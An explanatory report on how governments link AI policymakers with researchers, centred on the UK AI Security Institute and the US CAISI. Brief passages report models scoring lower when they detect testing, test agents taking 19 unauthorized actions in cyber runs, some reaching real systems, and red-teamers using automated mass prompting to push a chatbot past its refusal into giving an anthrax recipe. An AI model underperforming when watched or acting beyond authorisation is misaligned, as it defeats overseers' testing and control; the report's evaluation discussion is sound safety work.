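# Science translators and technical experts in government: how states connect AI policymakers with researchers to assess frontier risks

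## What gap do science translators fill between AI researchers and policymakers?

Science translators turn research findings into advice officials can act on, and turn officials' questions into ones researchers can answer. They have long worked in fields like environmental policy and public health. Governments now also need them to judge the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text and code and answer scientific questions, and the same skills can help someone plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. The officials who must respond to these risks rarely have the training to assess them. Many researchers with that training work for the companies that build the models.

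### Why governments lack first-hand knowledge

Companies build nearly all of the leading AI systems. Of the 95 notable models that the research group Epoch AI recorded for 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the figures describe prominent models, which are the ones that matter here, rather than the whole field. Cost is a large part of the reason companies dominate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few universities or ministries could spend that much to check somebody else's result.

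Developers also know things they do not publish, such as what data they used, what safety problems came up during development, and how a model did in internal tests. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public. Some of this secrecy has ordinary commercial and security reasons, but it leaves outsiders with little information to work with. Companies and other developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and Stanford HAI found that the most capable models were also the least transparent. Governments also lacked a settled way to ask developers for information. Matt Clifford, who helped design the British task force that became the first AI safety institute, told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with each other but, until recently, had none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic.

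A government with access to an AI model can test it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark, one common kind, counts how many of a fixed list of tasks the model completes successfully. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and change their approach as they see how the model responds. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on such tests, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing how the tests work. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its behaviour in real use. In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable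 models. Some models can also distinguish a test from ordinary use, and in experiments some have scored lower when tested than in other settings.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about harm takes much longer to collect. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on weak evidence may entrench an ineffective or harmful rule, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may get it only after the damage is done. The same warning is central to the *Preliminary Report* that the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released in July 2026.

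Officials in Washington faced the dilemma that summer. At the US government's request, OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to leave time for capability assessments, and launched it publicly on July 9, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (2026). A short delay like this is a fairly small sacrifice for the evidence it yields, provided that competent people do the assessments. Executive Order 14409 provides for the selection of trusted partners, but the title has no established criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, so nobody can properly check who qualifies.

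In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies act on the best evidence they have, state what they do not know and fix "if-then" triggers in advance. If a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears, stricter controls start automatically. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and it mostly shifts the difficulty to choosing the triggers and recognising when a model has reached one.

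*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, argues that governments lack political will rather than evidence, and blames low awareness. It says that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that AI safety in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The claim about policymakers is the essay's own estimate. If it is roughly right, another research paper would not help much, but people able to hold that conversation would.

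### Translators, brokers and embedded experts

The phrase "science translator" has no single agreed origin, and writers use several related terms for much the same work. On Think Tanks' *Evidence translators' role in evidence-informed policymaking* uses "evidence translators" for people and organisations that identify, filter, interpret, adapt, contextualise and communicate evidence so that it informs policy. Under that definition, researchers and officials who do this work are translators too.

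Science translators are also commonly called knowledge brokers. *Knowledge Brokers at the Science-Policy interface*, by Bortolus, Hewitt and colleagues, describes them as intermediaries who translate between otherwise disconnected groups and match what one side needs to know with what the other produces. Its explanation of why the role exists applies to AI with little change. Researchers prefer comprehensive theories and often need years to finish their work, while officials need an answer soon, in a form they can apply. The two sides may also use the same word for different things. For example, a machine-learning researcher may use "capability" to mean a score on a task, while a defence official uses it to mean something an enemy can do. The paper identifies seven groups of brokers, including academies, government expert groups, think tanks, industry bodies and consultants. Bortolus and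 colleagues worked on biosecurity and environmental management, and they do not present the list as complete.

A boundary organisation does this work while answering to both sides. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets three criteria. The organisation lets people create and use objects that serve both science and politics, such as a patent, which gives a scientist priority and a politician a measure of research output. It involves people from both sides, along with professional mediators. It also has a separate line of accountability to each side. The report's example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995. Guston and colleagues argue that answering to opposing authorities keeps such a body stable. The office's closure casts some doubt on that argument, since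 Congress abolished it mainly to show fiscal discipline, despite its reputation for neutrality. However, the report presents the theory as a hypothesis still to be tested against cases.

Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, distinguishes four idealised roles for individual experts. The pure scientist stays out of policy. The science arbiter answers questions that science can settle. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, whereas the honest broker clarifies or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites, which show people possible destinations without recommending one. He doubts that one person can often do this on a contested issue, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he prefers committees. 4S's *From Honest Brokers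 to Thoughtful Partisans?* explains that, in Pielke's scheme, an expert facing high uncertainty and disputed values can only be an issue advocate or an honest broker. Frontier AI meets both conditions, so a translator who claims only to pass on the facts about it has probably misunderstood the job.

An embedded expert is a technical specialist who works inside government, as an employee or on loan, rather than advising from outside. Marc Saner, for example, was science adviser in Canada's natural resources ministry from 2022 to 2025, on loan from the University of Ottawa. A translator is defined by the work they do rather than where they do it, so an engineer who runs tests all day in a ministry may not be one, while a professor who never leaves the university may be.

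### The tasks of translation

Science translators have five tasks: finding the evidence, judging its quality, stating the uncertainty, relating the evidence to a decision and taking questions back to researchers. To illustrate these tasks, suppose a company is about to release a model that passes 6 of 10 steps in a test of a hazardous skill. A minister sees the figure and asks whether to act.

The translator first has to find other evidence to compare with the model's score, because one score means little by itself. Suppose that the company's previous model passed 3 steps, and that novices with only a search engine passed 5. The new model's 6 steps are then just one more than the novices passed. But they include two that every novice failed, so a novice working with the model might pass 7, more than either passes alone. Translators rarely have such clear comparisons available. *Influential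 scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) links the weak presence of AI governance research in international policy to the lack of a single coordinating hub, although the study counts citations and so misses informal contact. Where the translator looks also matters. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), an analysis of public comments to regulators, commenters from universities, government and civil society supplied more research and legal citations than others did.

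The quality of the test also matters, including whether the model carried out the steps or only answered multiple-choice questions about them, and whether the testers had switched off its safeguards. The number of attempts matters a good deal too. Suppose the testers allowed one try per step, and the model failed a step on which it has a one-in-five chance of success. With five independent tries, its chance of passing that step at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so a patient user could get further than the test suggests.

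Ten steps are also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all the tasks the skill requires, a score of 6 out of 10 would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of anywhere from about 31% to 83%. They were not drawn at random, so the real uncertainty is larger and cannot be calculated with a formula. The translator can still explain whether each doubt makes the risk higher or lower than the score suggests. Better prompting would raise the score, but the need for materials and practical skill lowers the danger that a given score implies. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which covers structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, recommends plain English and clear visual information for senior officials because they may misread technical terms. The translator might tell this minister, "The model probably cannot take a novice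 through the whole process. We are not confident of that, and we expect the next model to do better."

This evidence doesn't settle whether to act. To help the minister decide, the translator lays out the options and the drawbacks of each. The company could release the model now, strengthen its safeguards on the two steps that novices cannot do alone, or wait a month for a second test. The minister could also announce a trigger of Xavier's kind, such as restricted access for any later model that passes a third of those steps. Angela McLean, the British government's chief science adviser, estimates that writing a report is about 10% of the work and that taking it to the people who should use it is the rest, according to Rice University's *Why governments need science advice*. McLean cannot make ministers use the advice, and prefers the phrase "taking account of" science to "following" it.

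Then the minister asks whether a person with no training could do this, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. The test measured neither. The translator can turn the first question into a study in which one group of novices attempts a task with the model and another attempts the same task with only a search engine. Researchers who reviewed hundreds of cases of such go-betweens wrote in The Conversation that translators often build two-way relationships as well as simplifying findings for officials. This exchange works better if it starts early. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, treats it as a misconception that policy engagement begins after publication. Governments can also give researchers data that they could not get alone, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks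 policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers for this reason.

### Two ways to distort the message

Findings can also be distorted without anyone acting in bad faith. Each summary on the way from the testers to the minister is shorter than the last, and the caveats tend to be cut first. "Passed 6 of 10 steps, one attempt each, under test conditions" becomes "60% of the way to a weapon", which wrongly treats all steps as equal and the score as a measure of progress toward a weapon. Saner, in *A Compass for the Science-Policy Interface*, observes that policymakers often overestimate the precision of science. A number without its caveats encourages this mistake. Summaries can also understate risk, as when "did not complete the process" becomes "safe". Bengio and colleagues warn that testers' failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

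It is harder to detect when a translator selects results to support a preferred outcome. One who wants to stop the release reports that the score doubled from 3 to 6 but leaves out the novices with the search engine. Another who wants the release to go ahead reports the one-step lead over the search engine and omits the two steps that no novice could do. Every figure in both versions is true. Pielke calls this stealth issue advocacy, in which the expert hides a preference behind the authority of science. He does not object to experts who advocate openly. A minister with only one adviser is unlikely to notice the omission, which is a practical reason to have more than one source of advice.

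### The main channels

Governments draw on experts through five main channels: institutes, fellowships, advisory services for legislators, expert panels and evaluators outside government. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is a research organisation within a ministry. The table shows typical arrangements, though individual ones vary.

| Channel | Who employs the expert | How long the link lasts | What information it can reach |
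|---|---|---|---|
| Technical institute | A ministry or government agency | Years, if budget and staff hold | Unreleased models and company data where developers grant access; classified material for cleared staff |
| Fellowship or secondment | A sponsor, the home employer or the host office | Months to a few years | The host office's internal papers; seldom developers' confidential data |
| Legislative adviser | The legislature, one of its members or a sponsor | One inquiry to a whole career | Published research, testimony and documents that the legislature can obtain |
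| Expert panel | Usually a university, company or institute, which the expert does not leave | One report or a fixed term | Mainly published research, with comments from governments and companies |
| Outside evaluator | A private firm or non-profit | One test or one contract | Whatever access the developer or government grants, often in confidence |

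## How does a state build a technical AI institute inside a ministry?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the first state-backed organisation to specialise in the safety of advanced AI. Its staff test frontier models, study ways to make them safer and tell ministers what they find. It is an ordinary part of a government department, with no founding law and no legal powers of its own. This made it quick to set up, but it also meant AISI could not require access when a foreign government asked developers to withhold their models in 2026.

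### From task force to institute

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article republished by The Star, traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even them. That year the government created the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines and was led by a venture capitalist rather than a career official. The AI taskforce was also led by an investor, Ian Hogarth, who now chairs AISI.

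The vaccine task force's speed and outside leadership also suited AI, but its temporary status did not, because AI developers keep releasing new models. A vaccine task force can close once people are vaccinated. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Sunak announced a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute.

According to a UK Parliament transcript, the chair of a Lords committee observed at a 2023 hearing that ministers had begun the year talking about AI's opportunities and had moved towards talking about safety once the Taskforce existed. Viscount Camrose, the minister, replied that there might be a "false dichotomy" between safety and innovation.

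The institute grew quickly. By the Seoul summit in May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and plans for a San Francisco office, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note in Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser on AI risk at AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the new name reflects a focus on larger-scale risks, including cyberattacks. In April 2024 the staff were testing models for cyber skills, chemical and biological knowledge, weak safeguards and autonomy, and all four were still on the agenda under the new name in 2026.

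Ministers also considered moving the AI Security Institute (AISI) out of the ministry. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports of a planned bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, which a minister funds but does not run from day to day. Parliament has passed no such law, so AISI remains a directorate whose parent ministry can change. For most of its life it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). But in October 2026, the AI minister set out the government's position in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) on behalf of the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while AISI's website still named DSIT.

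### Staff and money

In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) counted over 100 technical staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), roughly three times the number at the time of the Seoul summit. By June, AISI had about 200 staff in total, including policy, operations and national security staff, according to *Director AISI*, its advertisement for one of its two top jobs. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees probably covers only technical staff.

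The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The Star reports total government backing of £360 million, which would last about five and a half years at that rate. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about US$10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026, days before the annual budget, the government promised AISI another £120 million. That is nearly two years of its existing funding, though the yearly increase depends on how long the money has to last. A further £100 million will pay for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats.

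The £66 million comes to £330,000 for each of 200 people, but staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000. A large share must go to things other than salaries, such as grants to outside researchers. One grant programme, the Alignment Project, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams. AISI's researchers also have priority access to a national supercomputing programme worth over £1.5 billion, access that few university groups could match.

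### Hiring like a start-up

AISI's leaders say they designed it "like a startup in the government". Hiring is a large part of this in practice. The civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, under rules that the Civil Service Commission enforces, but the people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after they applied.

The law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them, and AISI requested some in 2024. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting pilot of "Class Approvals". AISI could recruit a small number of people within set limits on the type of job and the method of selection. In return, it had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on how it used the exceptions. The Commission also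 publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. It was satisfied enough with the pilot to raise the allowance, and has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

This seems a sensible compromise, since the Commission relaxed the procedure but kept the scrutiny. The drawback is that exceptions of this kind bring in specialist skills for a fixed period, so AISI has to keep recruiting. Its own recruitment team seeks out people who would not otherwise apply, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deputy Director Talent Operations*, a job advertisement from March 2026.

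Some civil service rules still cause problems. Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff and that name-blind recruitment can make rare technical talent harder to spot. Security clearance is probably the hardest problem to solve. The process is long and can exclude experts who lack many years of UK residence. The researcher who best understands a dangerous result may therefore be unable to attend the classified meeting about it.

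### Pairing researchers with policy staff

AISI draws its leaders from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. In mid-2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Leaders from the companies know how developers build models and whom to call when a test finds something alarming, while a former intelligence official knows which threats the agencies already worry about.

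The institute also divides its top job between a director and a chief research officer, whom the June advertisement describes as "equal co-leaders". The director is in charge of policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer sets the scientific direction. Neither side can therefore treat the other as a support service, although a serious disagreement would presumably have to go to the department. By the end of November AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who both signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

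Below them, a strategy team does much of the translating. It had nine members in March 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, a job advertisement for the team. Its members come from the civil service, technology companies and consulting, and they work with both ministers' private offices and the researchers. The new recruit would lead AISI's advice to ministers on AI security and prepare them for questions in Parliament. As part of the interview, candidates wrote a ministerial briefing of at most two pages on a topical AI issue. They could use AI, but had to disclose the model and their prompts.

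The same team clears legal obstacles for the researchers. Its recent work included reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking, and to the rules on testing for explicit material. AISI can take such problems to the officials who draft the law, while a university laboratory could only write to the government and might not get an answer. This access is one of the better reasons to put a laboratory inside a ministry.

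Nine people is a small team to serve more than 100 technical specialists, even with help from other policy staff. According to the advertisement, the team wants to expand its work with ministers because politicians are taking more interest in AI risk.

### The line to the Prime Minister

Formally, several layers of management separate AISI's researchers from the Prime Minister. Until September 2026, Leung bypassed those layers by holding two full-time posts, as AISI's chief technology officer and as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. This let her explain what she learned from AISI's tests directly to the Prime Minister.

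She had many other responsibilities. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credits her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for AI investment. In 2025 she travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year. The joint post also created a conflict of interest, because a prime minister could not get an independent opinion of AISI's work or budget from an adviser who helped run the institute.

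On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would step back from both jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She would become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government had no successor ready to advise the Prime Minister and promised to appoint one "in due course". Because Leung had held both jobs, her departure left gaps in both AISI and Downing Street. The next day, Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold their new models from AISI.

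The government still had people who understood the subject. The AI Taskforce that Leung now advises is a new unit at the centre of government, separate from the task force of 2023. Its head is Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Narayan has a seat at the cabinet table. But these connections also depend on who holds which job. A more durable arrangement would give AISI's directors a standing right to brief the Prime Minister, whoever the adviser is.

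### From an offer of access to a briefing

AISI starts work on an unreleased model when the developer offers access. DSIT says AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers, and by March 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it released its findings just six days after the announcement.

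The testers run the model through sets of tasks, often with Inspect, AISI's free software for building and scoring evaluations. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. The Star describes four experts asking a chatbot how to make an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The article withholds the chatbot's name for safety reasons.

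These tests carry their own risks, especially when the model is an agent that can act on other computers. In 122 cyber test runs in July 2026, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized, and some reached real systems, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI found no resulting harm.

The testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer tries to fix the problem and reports back. Developers cooperate even though no law requires them to, partly because they get expert testing from people who can draw on the security services' knowledge, and they hear about weaknesses before their customers or critics do.

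AISI has to turn its test results into advice for the government. Suppose the red team breaks a model's safeguards a week before its planned release. The researchers can say how long the attack took and how much skill it needed. The strategy team adds what the company has promised to fix and what the minister could do in the meantime, and the director advises ministers and senior officials. If the finding concerns a specific threat, AISI also works with the national security agencies. It shares findings with allied governments too.

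AISI publishes only some of its work, including research papers, software and broad findings such as its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that publishing tested evidence should build trust and inform policy. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two studies from 26 October 2026 alone, both on AI models for biology. One found that removing dangerous material from a model's training data works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo it. This finding is useful to developers and gives attackers little help.

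AISI shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies. Secrecy makes sense for the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard. But it also means outside researchers cannot check some of the work, and Parliament may never learn whether ministers ignored a warning.

### What AISI cannot do

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It is also not a regulator, so if its testers find a serious flaw, they can tell the company and warn ministers, but they cannot order a repair or delay a release.

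In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) new models until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already limited its Mythos 5.1 model to a set of American organisations, and AISI did not receive it.

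The Trump administration then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October repeated in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access, nearly three times as long as AISI took to publish its findings on the first Mythos model.

Access to a model also doesn't give testers full knowledge of it. According to The Star, researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) are not told how companies train and make the top models. The institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but withhold their data and training records. The missing information affects what a test can prove. If a model refuses 100 dangerous requests, testers would want to know whether its developer trained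 it on very similar ones, because then the refusals would be weak evidence of how it would handle a different kind of request.

Wallich adds that evaluation tends to lag behind deployment. More staff would help with the lag but would not close the evaluation gap between tests and real use.

### Is it still fit for purpose?

Taylor (2026) raised this question in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in October 2026 in Parliament's magazine The House. Taylor wrote that AISI keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress in AI but treads a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute relies on the goodwill of companies that many people now want the government to control.

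Narayan had defended the institute on 12 October by comparing it to an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with only four inspectors at first. Narayan concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and praised AISI as an example.

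The comparison is a good argument for having AISI, but it also shows that AISI lacks a legal right of access. Its testers have to wait for an invitation, whereas the 1833 Act gave factory inspectors the right to enter a mill. Narayan did not rule out changing this, saying that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". In August he had also declined to rule out a legal requirement for testing before release.

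Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, and identified ten gaps in the rules around it. Among other gaps, there is no statutory power to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. The committee's complaint is mainly about what happens before and after AISI's tests, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model, or action when the company and the government disagree about its safety.

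A legal right of access would help, but it might not have prevented the interruption in September. The most advanced models come mainly from American and Chinese companies, which the committee describes as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But with such a law in place in September, an American company would have had to choose between it and a request from the White House, and could have avoided the choice by launching later in Britain. A legal duty could also weaken cooperation, because companies may show a research partner things they would hide from an inspector. The best answer is probably to put the duty to give access into law and have a separate regulator enforce it, so that AISI's researchers can keep working with the companies.

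Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to support British firms that test and verify AI systems, by developing Inspect into an industry standard and helping to set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. They also suggest research on how to verify what AI systems are doing and trace the actions of agents. They warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and supporting the testing firms would need a political decision to widen its mandate.

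Much of this work could continue during another dispute with Washington, but it would be a poor substitute for early access to models. Ministers can get advice on standards and procurement elsewhere, while very few people in the British government can tell them what an unreleased model can do.

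## What happens to a technical institute when political priorities change?

AISI's American counterpart has survived a change of president, two changes of name and the loss of three directors, one of whom had only just started. It still tests frontier models and remains part of the same standards agency. In 2026, however, the White House gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies, and officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations. Much of the evidence for that year comes from unnamed officials, some of whom were probably taking sides in a dispute between departments, so it matters which events are confirmed by a document or a named spokesperson.

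### A home in a standards agency

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction. NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards and cannot license or ban an AI model, so companies risked little by cooperating. Meyer reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had agreed by early 2024 to help with the institute's guidelines, though Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not. The institute and AISI also jointly tested a model before its release, according to NIST's list of the centre's news.

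Biden had acted by executive order, so the next president could change or close the institute without asking Congress. AISI has no founding law either, but it has kept growing. The lack of a statute starts to matter when political support weakens.

### The cuts and the new mission of 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded Biden's order but left the institute in place. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February, and NIST's director had already left. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

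The plan targeted employees on probation, which typically covers the first year in a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was new. A rule like this tends to remove the people with the most recent experience of frontier research, because they are the newest hires. The institute then loses their contacts at AI companies and their sense of which test results to distrust, and their successors can't recover either from written records.

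Meyer described dismissals that were planned but not yet completed, and gave no headcount for the institute. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had commented when the article appeared. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their grasp of AI at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been a cover for "censorship and regulations" for too long, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Commerce Department kept CAISI within NIST and asked it to develop evaluation methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. It also tasked CAISI with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This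 second task is a poor fit with testing, because an organisation that defends American models abroad has a reason not to look too hard for their faults.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre's current mission. The centre took this name in autumn 2026, and "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Under this mission, evaluators are supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. That is a sensible use of a small staff's time, but it faces the evidence dilemma, since a risk is easiest to demonstrate after it has caused some harm.

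The work changed less than the language did. The centre kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, although observers had expected a turn from safety towards accelerating AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. An unnamed official said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

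Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. Axios cited reports that officials pushed him out after four days in the job, while Mitchell's unnamed sources said he was still in onboarding. Neither account includes a public explanation from the department. At the time, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and had declared it a supply chain risk. The dispute may have contributed to Burns's removal, but no named official confirmed this.

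Burns would have brought first-hand knowledge of how two leading developers build and test their models, which AISI's leaders also have. The episode may also discourage other researchers from joining government, if they conclude that they could lose a government job over a former employer's disputes.

Under Fall, CAISI initially gained links with industry. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. xAI had stayed out of the institute's work under Biden. The announcement disappeared from the website within days. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports, without naming a source, that CAISI's staff were told to remove it but not why. The agreements probably survived. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* took the redirected web address as a sign that the testing relationships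 continued.

Fall resigned after three months. Commerce spokesperson Benno Kass confirmed the resignation to Axios' *Scoop*, and an unnamed official added that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement had called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit, at least in the part Mitchell quoted. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, also became the institute's acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still open in November.

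### The June order

A dispute over who should test frontier models was behind these changes. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies should test models like Anthropic's Mythos. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would regard safety testing as a weapon, as The Next Web reported. Their warning about other countries looked stronger by September, when the cyber director's office asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

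On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing of an order that would have given CAISI a formal mandate, saying it might weaken America's advantage. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, put other agencies in charge. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. They also decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.

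The order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the tests, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). It therefore moved responsibility away from the civilian team with the most practice at testing frontier models. The article is sharply critical of the administration, but its point about staffing is hard to dismiss. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury has more expertise in threats to banks than in AI. The order also does not explain how CISA or the NSA will staff the testing.

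The NSA largely escaped the staff cuts, and it can probably compare a model's hacking skill with techniques it has seen foreign governments use. CAISI can't make that comparison from public information, and NIST describes the centre's role as leading "unclassified evaluations". If specialists from both worked on the same model, officials would get a better assessment than either could give alone.

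Ten days after the order, before the new testing process could have begun, the Commerce Department's export control bureau directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau apparently acted after a tip from another company. A government with technical experts can still make a major decision without waiting for their tests.

### The halt on publishing

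On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. These sources identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue testing and share its results inside the government.

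Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

CAISI still published some of its work. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and AISI of another Chinese model. It included a chart of how often various models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In October, CAISI issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), NIST and CISA produced them with the NSA. Some of the work done with security agencies has therefore been public.

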